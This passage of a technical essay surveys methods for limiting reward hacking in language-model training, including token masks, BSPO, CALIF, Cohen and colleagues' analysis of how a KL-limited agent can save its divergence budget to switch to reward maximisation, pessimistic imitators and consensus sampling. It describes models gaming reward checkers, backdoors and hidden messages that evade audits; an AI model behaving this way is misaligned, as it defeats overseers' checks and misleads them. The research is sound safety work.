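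Developers have mostly stayed with KL. Lambert notes that many alternative penalties appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next, as developers simplify their methods. Theorists remain interested, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites the combined penalty as evidence that measures other than KL can reduce over-optimisation. It also notes that researchers still lack a unified analysis of the wider family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared.

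## Masks and support constraints

KL and chi-squared penalties lower the training objective for every departure from the reference model. A mask instead forbids any output whose reference probability is below a *floor*, and the policy can distribute its probability freely among the allowed outputs.

Suppose the reference model takes some action 1% of the time and the trained policy always takes it. The KL divergence is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 99. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could take the action at most 10% of the time. A mask with a floor of 0.01 would let the policy always take it, without penalty.

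In the four-answer example, a policy trained under a mask always gives the allowed answer with the highest proxy reward.

| Floor | Allowed answers | Answer the policy gives | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ordinary | Ordinary | 1 |
| 0.01 | Ordinary, good | Good | 2 |
| 0.0001 | Ordinary, good, hack | Hack | −10 |
| 0.0000001 | All four | Hack | −10 |

Any floor between 0.001 and 0.099 gives a true reward of 2. That beats the best result from a quantilizer (1.88), best-of-n (1.64), a chi-squared penalty (1.53) or a KL penalty (1.094), because the mask removes the hack and lets the policy give the good answer every time. But if the floor drops from 0.001 to 0.0009, the policy goes from never hacking to always hacking. Under the other methods, true reward falls more gradually as designers relax the limit.

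A mask on complete outputs with a floor of $\varepsilon$ has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with $q = \varepsilon$, but the two methods protect against different harms. A mask blocks any harmful output that is rarer than the floor, while a quantilizer can make such an output more common. However, a masked policy can give a harmful output every time if that output is more common than the floor. For example, if the reference model gives a harmful output 2% of the time, a policy with a floor of 0.01 may always give it, whereas a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ gives it at most 20% of the time.

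### Offline reinforcement learning

Support constraints have been used in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try new actions. The agent usually learns a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward that follows each action in each state. It learns an action's value partly from the estimated value of the best action in the next state. If the records contain no example of that next action, its estimated value is an extrapolation, and picking the highest estimate favours overestimates.

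Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. In one test with a simulated one-legged robot, they trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of experience, but only one agent chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. An agent that chooses its own actions will eventually try one it overrates and discover its real value, but an offline agent cannot correct its estimate this way.

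Their remedy was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A second network learns to propose actions like those in the records, and the agent adjusts these proposals slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted the method to Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, much as a language model chooses from a list of tokens. This version outperformed all the earlier algorithms in the comparison.

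Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, objected that BCQ keeps the agent too close to the recorded behaviour. If that behaviour was nearly random, a policy that has to match its probabilities will be nearly random too, even when the records contain enough information to learn a strong policy. Their method, BEAR, aims to restrict which actions the policy takes, but not how often it takes the allowed ones. With $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the recorded behaviour takes action $a$ in state $s$, the rule is

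$$\pi(a \mid s) = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \beta(a \mid s) < \varepsilon.$$

A low $\varepsilon$ makes the allowed set more likely to contain a good policy, but it also allows actions whose value estimates are less reliable. BEAR only approximates the rule, because the probabilities behind the recorded behaviour are unknown and the algorithm has to work from samples.

Language models trained against a reward model face a similar problem. The reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, so it must extrapolate to score replies unlike those in the set. The policy can generate such a reply, but this doesn't correct any error in the score, because the score comes from the same reward model.

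### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Dai and colleagues applied the offline approach to this problem in Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). Their allowed set comes from the reward model's training data, whereas a KL penalty usually compares the policy with the initial language model. BSPO is meant to keep the policy in the region that data covers, even if that region is far from where the policy started.

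The method needs an estimate of which tokens are familiar. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers. They train the combined network, called ScoreLM, to score the preferred reply in each pair above the other and to predict each next token in the dataset's replies. The prediction task has a weight of only 0.01 in training, and ScoreLM was about as accurate on test pairs as an ordinary reward model.

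ScoreLM's predicted probability for token $a$ after text $s$ serves as $\beta(a \mid s)$. In the theory, a token is supported if this probability is above zero, but the experiments used a threshold of 0.0001.

BSPO then changes how the value function learns. Under the standard rule, known as the Bellman equation, the value of adding token $a$ to text $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what the policy does next:

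$$Q(s,a) \;=\; r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the text with the new token and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. BSPO uses this rule only for supported tokens:

$$Q_\beta(s,a) \;=\; \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_\beta(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0,\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $Q_{\min}$ is no higher than the value of any possible continuation, so an unsupported token looks like the worst possible choice even if the reward model would have scored the finished reply highly.

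Suppose a half-finished reply can continue with a supported token that leads to a score of 2 or an unsupported one that leads to an inflated score of 5, and the policy picks each half the time. Ignoring discounting, ordinary training gives the half-finished reply a value of 3.5 and pushes the policy towards the unsupported token. Dai and colleagues instead give unsupported tokens the lowest value, set at −15, which reduces the half-finished reply's value to −6.5. The policy then learns to avoid the unsupported token and, for a while, the text that leads up to it. Once the policy stops choosing that token, the half-finished reply's value rises to 2, its ordinary value under the reward model.

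The main theoretical advantage of a support constraint over a KL penalty is that it can recover the best supported policy. A KL penalty changes the relative values of familiar replies as well as unfamiliar ones. Dai and colleagues proved that, with exact value estimates, every update produces a policy that uses only supported tokens, and that each policy is strictly better than the last until training reaches the best supported one.

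"Best" here means best according to the reward model, not true reward. If a hack uses only supported tokens and has the highest score, the theorem guarantees that training will converge on it. In practice, the policy can also still produce unsupported tokens, which a mask would prevent. It learns to avoid them only as well as its value network has learned to assign them low values.

### How it compared with the KL penalty

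The case for BSPO depends on the reward model being more accurate on supported replies than on unsupported ones. Its accuracy was 75.91% against 58.10% in the result described at the start, and repeats with two other random seeds gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%. The gap ranged from about 9 to 18 percentage points across the three seeds.

For the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" reward. It labelled 30,000 pairs, from which Dai and colleagues trained three proxies with between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using BSPO and five alternatives:

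- PPO with no penalty, and PPO with a KL penalty.
- Two methods that use four reward models together, one taking the lowest score and the other marking down replies on which the models disagree.
- Constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward at the level where earlier runs began to over-optimise.

Under BSPO, the proxy reward and the true reward both rose throughout training for all three proxies, and the true reward ended higher than under any alternative, most of which over-optimised. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward close to its target, but the true reward continued to change, so a steady proxy score did not prove that training had stopped doing damage. The number of unsupported tokens per reply rose sharply when the conventional methods began to over-optimise, but stayed low under BSPO.

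Dai and colleagues also ran the KL penalty with several coefficients, and those runs over-optimised at smaller divergences than BSPO reached without over-optimising. This supports their claim that closeness to the initial model is a poor substitute for knowing where the reward model is reliable, since a policy can diverge a lot while still producing familiar text, or produce unfamiliar text after diverging only slightly.

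The judge in these experiments is another learned reward model, so it may also misjudge unusual replies, and its errors could explain some of the apparent advantage of keeping the policy to familiar ones. A further test used GPT-4o as the judge. After 158 training steps, the BSPO model won 61.5% of comparisons with its starting point. The model trained on the lowest of several reward models' scores won 51.8%, and the one trained by PPO without a penalty won 46.8%. The test didn't include the KL penalty, the most common safeguard, so it doesn't show how BSPO compares with it.

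Thresholds from one in a million to one in ten thousand all prevented over-optimisation, so the exact value mattered less than the four-answer example might suggest. A threshold ten times above or below this range slowed improvement. BSPO also outperformed PPO and the ensemble methods when 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong. Dai and colleagues acknowledge a problem that no threshold solves: a user may send a prompt so unlike those in the reward data that the data doesn't really cover any reply to it.

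### Token masks in language-model training

Other methods remove unlikely tokens during generation. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) introduced an early one, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. At each step, the policy samples from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds some level $p$, usually 0.9. These probabilities come from a copy of the policy that the algorithm refreshes at regular intervals.

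In one test, a small GPT-2 model had to continue film reviews as positively as possible, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Perplexity, which is higher when GPT-2 assigns the text a lower probability, served as a rough measure of how unnatural the language was.

| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 |
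| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

Without the KL penalty, the masked policy raised the classifier's score as much as the unmasked one did, and its language deteriorated almost as much. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that models hack the reward without the penalty. The mask probably failed to prevent this because it is computed from a copy of the policy that is updated during training. If training makes strange wording more probable, the next copy also gives that wording a higher probability, so the mask allows it. Similarly, a KL penalty with a regularly updated reference model stops penalizing earlier drift. The test doesn't show how a mask from the frozen initial model would have performed.

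Recent token masks also follow the current policy, but were designed for other purposes. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep only the four most likely tokens at each step in *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*. Developers often exclude unlikely tokens when a model writes its practice answers, but then update the model as if every token had been available. Pang and colleagues store the allowed set and use it in the update as well, which reduces noise because the training signal no longer reaches tokens the model couldn't have chosen.

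With an 8-billion-parameter model and the GRPO algorithm, the mask in *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models* raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 34.7% to 38.3%. Average accuracy across six test sets rose from 36.2% to 37.9%, although accuracy on one of the six fell slightly. The gradients were smaller and steadier. Allowing four tokens worked better than allowing 32. The paper's later conference abstract attributes the gain to using the same allowed set in both stages, since restricting only the practice answers did not produce it.

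*Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a far looser mask to address a numerical problem. The fast software that generates practice answers and the more precise software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities from the same network. The possible mismatch is largest for unlikely tokens, and over thousands of tokens it can build up until training collapses. The paper's method, dynamic vocabulary pruning, removes any token less than $e^{-13}$ (about 1/440,000) times as likely as the most likely one. With this pruning, training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems remained stable. Combined with another correction, the method scored 26.55% above the uncorrected algorithm's best result.

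| Method | What decides which tokens are allowed | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| BSPO | A model of the reward model's training data | Reward hacking |
| NLPO | A recent copy of the policy | Task scores and natural language, with a check for reward hacking that it failed without a KL penalty |
| Promising Tokens | The policy that writes the practice answers | Accuracy and training stability |
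| Vocabulary pruning | The current policy | Training stability and accuracy |

The results for the two recent masks are not evidence that a mask prevents reward hacking, though the masks may be good engineering. Once a policy has begun to cheat, the tokens it needs for cheating will be among its most likely ones, so both masks will allow them.

### Hacks made of ordinary tokens

Even a mask from a frozen, trustworthy model has a serious weakness, because a harmful reply can consist entirely of ordinary tokens. Suppose a coding model learns to write programs that recognise a test's inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the problem. These programs can use common conditions and return statements, so no single token need be unusual.

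Token floors are so permissive because probabilities multiply, as they did for the quantilizer that made ten decisions in a row. With a floor of 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer can have a reference probability as low as

$$0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}.$$

The number of allowed answers is also enormous. If only two tokens pass the floor at each step, there are about $10^{30}$ 100-token answers, and with four tokens there are about $10^{60}$. Training can search this set for the answers the reward model overrates most.

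The same floor can remove far more typical answers. The reference model would write an answer with one token of probability 0.005 and 99 tokens of probability 0.9 about once in seven million attempts, vastly more often than the answer at $10^{-200}$. But the mask forbids the more likely answer because of its one uncommon token, which could be a person's name or an unusual but correct technical term.

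The theory behind BEAR has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on how much value errors can accumulate under a support constraint. The limit grows roughly in inverse proportion to how often the recorded behaviour visits the rarest state that allowed actions can reach. If a state can be reached only by taking twenty allowed actions in a row, each with probability 0.1, the recorded behaviour gets there about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, and the limit is too loose to be useful.

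Dai and colleagues found that the reward model was more accurate on replies made only of familiar tokens, which is partly reassuring, but it still chose wrongly on about a quarter of those pairs. Optimisation favours the errors that raise the score rather than sampling them at random.

### Thresholds for whole replies

Setting the floor on the probability of the complete reply would restore the cap of $1/\varepsilon$ on the probability ratio, but no useful value of $\varepsilon$ exists for long texts. If a typical token in a model's own writing has a log-probability of −1.5, a typical 100-token reply has a probability of about $10^{-65}$. A floor high enough to give a meaningful cap would forbid nearly everything the reference model writes, and it would favour very short replies. Designers can instead set the floor on the average log-probability per token, which removes most of the dependence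 on length but gives up the cap.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested an average of this kind directly against reward hacking. In its tasks, each prompt combines a request with constraints that a program can check, such as a required word count. The program rewards the model for meeting the constraints but doesn't check whether the reply answers the request. Even strong models exploit this gap. Given a prompt for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Judges rated the reply 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

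CALIF uses the frozen initial model to set a likelihood range for each prompt. Before training, that model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. CALIF then calculates each reply's average per-token likelihood given only the request. The constrained reply normally sets the lower end of the range and the unconstrained one the upper end. During training, a new reply gets a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood falls within the range and it meets at least one constraint. A reply below the range keeps the program's reward without the bonus, and one above the range gets no reward.

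Yoon and colleagues compared this with training on the program's reward alone, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows averages over five model settings, and an AI judge rated quality.

| Training | Prompts with constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Program's reward alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level but improved constraint compliance less than half as much as ordinary training did. Some of ordinary training's extra improvement was not worth having because it lowered quality. When ordinary training turned a failing reply into a passing one, quality fell by 2.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 points under CALIF.

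The upper end of the range matters because repetitive text is highly predictable. With only a floor on average likelihood, a model could still hack the reward by repeating itself. In tests on the smallest model, Yoon and colleagues tried a bonus that simply grew with the reply's likelihood. The model learned to repeat itself, its average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality dropped from 3.98 to 1.91. Removing only the upper limit from CALIF reduced quality to 3.51, and removing only the lower limit reduced it to 2.16.

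On the same model, they also strengthened the KL penalty until ordinary training no longer lowered quality. At that strength, the share of prompts whose constraints were met rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% under CALIF. This is good evidence that CALIF works better than the penalty in that training setup. But they used GRPO with the KL term in the loss, which often penalises the reversed divergence, so a correctly applied KL penalty might have done better.

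CALIF is also an incentive rather than a true mask. The bonus only matters among replies that earn some reward from the program, so a reply that meets the constraints but ignores the request still earns more than a good answer that fails every constraint. CALIF adds little computation, since it needs two reference replies per prompt before training and at most one more pass through the reference model for each new reply.

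Averaging also hides individual unlikely tokens. In a 100-token reply, one token with a probability of one in a million lowers the average log-probability by only about 0.14, which ordinary variation between replies could easily conceal. A token floor would catch that token immediately. Designers could combine the two limits, but a false statement in ordinary, confident prose could pass both, because neither checks whether a reply is true.

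## Whether the reference model can be trusted

All the guarantees so far compare the trained policy with the reference model, so they protect against harm only if the reference model rarely does harm itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where "trusted" distributions come from and how designers could estimate the average error of those distributions.

Developers usually train a model to imitate human behaviour and use that model as the reference. This can go wrong in three ways. The imitator may give some probability to things that no trusted person would do. It may have learned reward hacking, either from its data or in earlier training. Developers may also replace it with a newer model as training goes on.

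### Close to the imitator, far from the person

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the gap between an imitator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the person it imitates, whose behaviour is the trusted policy $\tau$. Training the imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ small, so the imitator gives high probability to what the person does. The safeguard then keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ small, where $\pi$ is the policy being trained. Small values for these two divergences don't guarantee that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ is small, which is what designers want.

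A trained policy can match the reference model exactly and still have infinite divergence from the person the reference model imitates. Suppose a careful person always chooses A, and the reference model imitating that person chooses B 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the reference model is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. If the trained policy is identical to the reference model, its divergence from the reference model is zero, which satisfies any limit. But its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes chooses B and the person never does. This divergence would still be infinite if the reference model chose B one time in a billion.

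The gap matters when the policy is optimised. If B has a high proxy reward, a policy that always chooses B has a KL divergence from the reference model of only $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. This calculation uses the reference model's 1% probability of choosing B, not the person's, which is zero.

### Behaviour after an unprecedented event

A better imitator would presumably give B less probability, but Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal one can't make the probability of certain kinds of behaviour very small in situations it has never seen. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that no computer can run exactly. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program of length $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more. Programs then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict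 the record of human actions.

The proof has five steps.

1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Write a second program that copies the first until some event $E$ happens, and from then on searches for the actions with the highest reward.
2. The second program is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits, which is what it takes to describe the event, the reward and the search. Its starting weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first program's.
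3. If $E$ has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions about everything in the record. The ratio of their weights is therefore still the same, however long the record is.
4. This holds for every program the imitator considers. When $E$ happens, the imitator must therefore put at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its total belief on the person now starting to maximise the reward.
5. Compared with the imitator, a policy that really does start maximising the reward is at most $2^{\Delta}$ times as likely to produce any given sequence of actions.

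The policy's KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its lifetime, is therefore at most

$$\Delta \ln 2 \;\approx\; 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats}.$$

The printed theorem gives a limit about twice as loose, but the tighter one follows from the same proof. One part of $\Delta$ depends on how close to the maximum reward the policy aims. This part can be small because the policy can aim slightly below the maximum, at a value that takes few bits to write down.

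The limit doesn't depend on how the person behaves. Even if the person would never pursue the reward in this way, the imitator has no evidence about what they would do after $E$, and maximising a simply described reward is a simple hypothesis. The policy can copy the imitator until something simple and new occurs, saving its whole divergence budget for that moment. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the first time that an agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House.

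The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent can get it only by taking control of the system that issues its rewards. Cohen and colleagues assume this without proof, though they find it plausible for very capable agents. They also assume the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy.

The size of $\Delta$ matters as well. A 1,000-bit program is only 125 characters long, but it allows a divergence of up to 693 nats. A chatbot limited to 10 nats for its only reply couldn't escape in the way this theorem describes, but an agent allowed 1 nat for each of a thousand actions could, if it saved up the allowance. With a penalty instead of a fixed limit, the agent incurs the penalty for switching once but collects the extra reward at every later step, so switching is worthwhile if the agent's lifetime is long enough.

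A strict cap on the probability ratio gives better protection here than a KL budget. Suppose $\Delta$ is 20 bits and the imitator makes the switch with a probability of about one in a million. A KL budget of 14 nats lets the policy switch every time. A quantilizer that samples whole lifetimes with $q = 0.01$ can raise that probability to at most about one in ten thousand. But quantilizing whole plans loses much of the gain in reward, as the ten-decision example showed.

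Cohen and colleagues also considered total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. It performs much worse than KL. With a limit of 0.01, a policy can move 1% of its probability to the highest-reward action, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the person and gives that action no probability. A KL limit prevents this because the policy must also give zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the reference.

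### Why more data barely helps

More data makes an imitator more accurate in familiar situations, and it includes some events that would otherwise have been unprecedented. The events that remain unprecedented take more bits to describe, so $\Delta$ rises, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

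The step count shows how slowly the safe divergence grows with more data. Reaching step number $2^{30}$, a little over a billion, can happen only once, and a program needs little more than the exponent, 30, to describe it. Each time the record doubles in length, it includes another power of two. As the record grows from a thousand steps to a billion, the exponent of the next power of two grows from 10 to 30, which takes about one more bit to write. So a million times as much data raises the safe divergence by less than one nat.

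Real imitators may not predict that people will change their behaviour just because the number of steps is round. But Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time, despite having enormous datasets.

### The teacher that stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference model. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

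A standard KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the teacher from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that can't exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and raised the budget gradually during training. They ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because the teacher got much less reward than in the others.

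The trained teachers drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so mutual silence brings a steady reward. The teacher used much of its allowed divergence from Mixtral on the first few empty replies. After that, staying silent added very little divergence, because Mixtral itself tends to continue a pattern once it has started. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher could establish the silence reliably, and it also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it established the silence only some of the time.

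GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts from the different teachers. The table shows how often it preferred the one with more optimisation.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the reference model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the reference model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, since a larger part of each conversation came after the switch. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the divergence per token, which can look negligible. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token.

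The experiment is also relevant to how an imitator differs from the people it imitates. A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy consistently do what the reference model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained policy was further from real people than from Mixtral. But they based this on plausibility rather than measurement, and Mixtral's training text may include blank scripts and worksheets in which nobody speaks.

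Cohen and colleagues are cautious about how far the experiment supports the theorem. Silence was simple, but not because it maximised the reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal behaviour tends to be simple. It did show that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern while incurring only a small one-time penalty. Cohen and colleagues consider both the model and the training too weak to show the full failure. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but argue that it stands for very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to that ideal.

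A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compares the result to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. The commenter suggests applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well as to tokens. A summary of the silent lesson would look odd even though each blank line after the first few is easy to predict. The commenter adds that someone would have to test whether odd summaries get low probabilities.

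### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the person, so it gives an action some probability if any plausible hypothesis allows it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed a pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis.

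Suppose two hypotheses about a driver remain plausible. One gives braking a probability of 0.9 and swerving 0.1, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.3. The pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 0.7, swerves with probability 0.1, and asks the driver what to do with probability 0.2. If a third plausible hypothesis gives swerving a probability of 0, the imitator never swerves on its own initiative.

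A parameter $\alpha$ determines which hypotheses count as plausible. The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the true description of the person has starting weight $w$, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. For 99% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be a hundredth of $w$.

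The safety guarantee takes one line. As long as the true description is in the set, the lowest probability can't be higher than the person's own, so

$$\pi_{\text{pess}}(y) \le \tau(y) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pess}}).$$

Any policy that stays within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator also stays within 10 nats of the real person. If the person would never do something, a policy with finite divergence never does it either. The same inequality covers the other safeguards, since capping the probability ratio to the pessimistic imitator also caps the ratio to the person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

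The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step, summed over all time, have a finite expected total. The agent may ask infinitely often, but less and less frequently. In a toy test, an imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting from about half a million hypotheses about the agent it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

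The proven limit is far weaker than that result. With two possible actions, $w$ equal to one in a million and $\alpha$ a hundredth of that, the limit on the sum is about $5 \times 10^{31}$, so the agent could ask for help at every step for longer than any system will run. The limit is also for an agent that only imitates, and an agent that pursues a reward may reach unfamiliar situations more often and so need more help.

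The true description of the person also has to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is unrealistic in many settings. Designers must choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$, and there is no general guidance on how to estimate $w$.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a related design that does not use imitation. Their agent pursues reward while making pessimistic assumptions about the world, and it defers to a human mentor less and less often. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor. They also expect it to do modestly better, but give only informal arguments for this.

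### Practical approximations

Nobody knows how to run the pessimistic imitator at a realistic scale, and Cohen and colleagues could not test their remedy. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses. But they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every important hypothesis.

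When such a group of models generates text, the effect of their disagreement compounds with each token. If they disagree enough to leave 5% of the probability unassigned at each token, the system would finish a 200-token reply without asking for help less than once in 28,000 attempts.

Later work on combining models arrives at nearly the same rule. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) start with $k$ models, at least $s$ of which are safe, but they don't assume we know which ones. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and computes that output's probability under every model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections, it gives no answer.

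For example, suppose two of three models must be safe. If all three give an output the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it. If two give it a probability of 0.02 and the third gives it 0.5, the algorithm accepts it one time in nine. When $s$ and $R$ are both 1, the probability of each output is the lowest that any model gives it. This is also true of the pessimistic imitator, but the pessimistic imitator asks for help when this algorithm would decline to answer.

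Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of their algorithm producing an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, for any definition of "unsafe". In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. The algorithm never returned one, and the share of prompts it declined fell from 37% at $R = 1$ to zero at $R = 4$. But the test was easy, because the source that hid the number gave its own picture a probability of one, which made the picture stand out.

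They didn't test the method on language models, and they warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, in which case the algorithm would nearly always decline. They suggest that short, tightly specified answers are more promising. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the group. Both methods filter the outputs of existing models, and neither has served as the reference in reinforcement learning. Neither method works if every model in the group has the same fault.

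### When the reference model already hacks

A pessimistic imitator protects against behaviour that people never show, but not against bad behaviour they do show, such as cheating. Public code includes programs written to pass a test without solving the problem, and a model that imitates such code faithfully will sometimes do the same. A reference model may also have been trained earlier with reinforcement learning that rewarded hacks.

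If the reference model already hacks often, a limit on the probability ratio gives little protection, because it only caps how many times more often the trained policy can hack. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, for example, can make an output at most 100 times more likely. It therefore hacks at most 1% of the time if the reference model hacks in one output out of 10,000, but may hack every time if the reference model hacks in one out of 100.

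The KL divergence can be smaller, and so look better, when the reference model hacks more often. If a policy always hacks, but uses each hack with the same relative frequency as the reference model does, its divergence is $\ln(1/h)$, where $h$ is the reference model's rate of hacking. That is 9.2 nats if $h$ is one in 10,000, but only 2.3 nats if $h$ is one in 10. A developer therefore can't tell from a small divergence alone whether the policy avoids hacking or the reference model often hacks too.

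Designers who choose $q$ to keep the risk below some level therefore need a good estimate of the reference model's average error. If they underestimate it by a factor of ten, the real limit on the risk is ten times what they intended.

Designers can estimate how often the reference hacks by checking a sample of its outputs, but the sample must be large. If they find no hacks in $n$ outputs, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. To be that confident that a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will hack at most 1% of the time, they need to show that the reference hacks less than once in 10,000 outputs, which takes about 30,000 outputs without a single hack. The outputs must also come from the kinds of tasks that the trained policy will face.

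Checking also works only if reviewers can recognise a hack. Kalai and colleagues emphasise that some harms are provably undetectable by inspection, such as secret messages in ordinary-looking text and certain planted weaknesses in code. A model may also contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only on a particular prompt. An audit would miss the backdoor if it didn't include that prompt, and training on the prompt could then make the bad behaviour much more common.

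Improving the reference model directly tightens the quantilizer's limit on hacking. If developers retrain the reference model on carefully checked examples and this removes nine-tenths of its hacks, the limit becomes about ten times stricter at the same $q$. Developers can do this retraining before they know what the trained policy will exploit.

### When the reference model moves

A developer may run several rounds of training and, in each round, penalise the policy for moving away from the previous round's model. The change in each round may look small, but the changes add up, and the final policy can end up far from the original model.

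As already mentioned, $k$ such rounds are equivalent to one round with coefficient $\beta/k$ if the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Starting from the first model $\pi_0$, the first round gives

$$\pi_1(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

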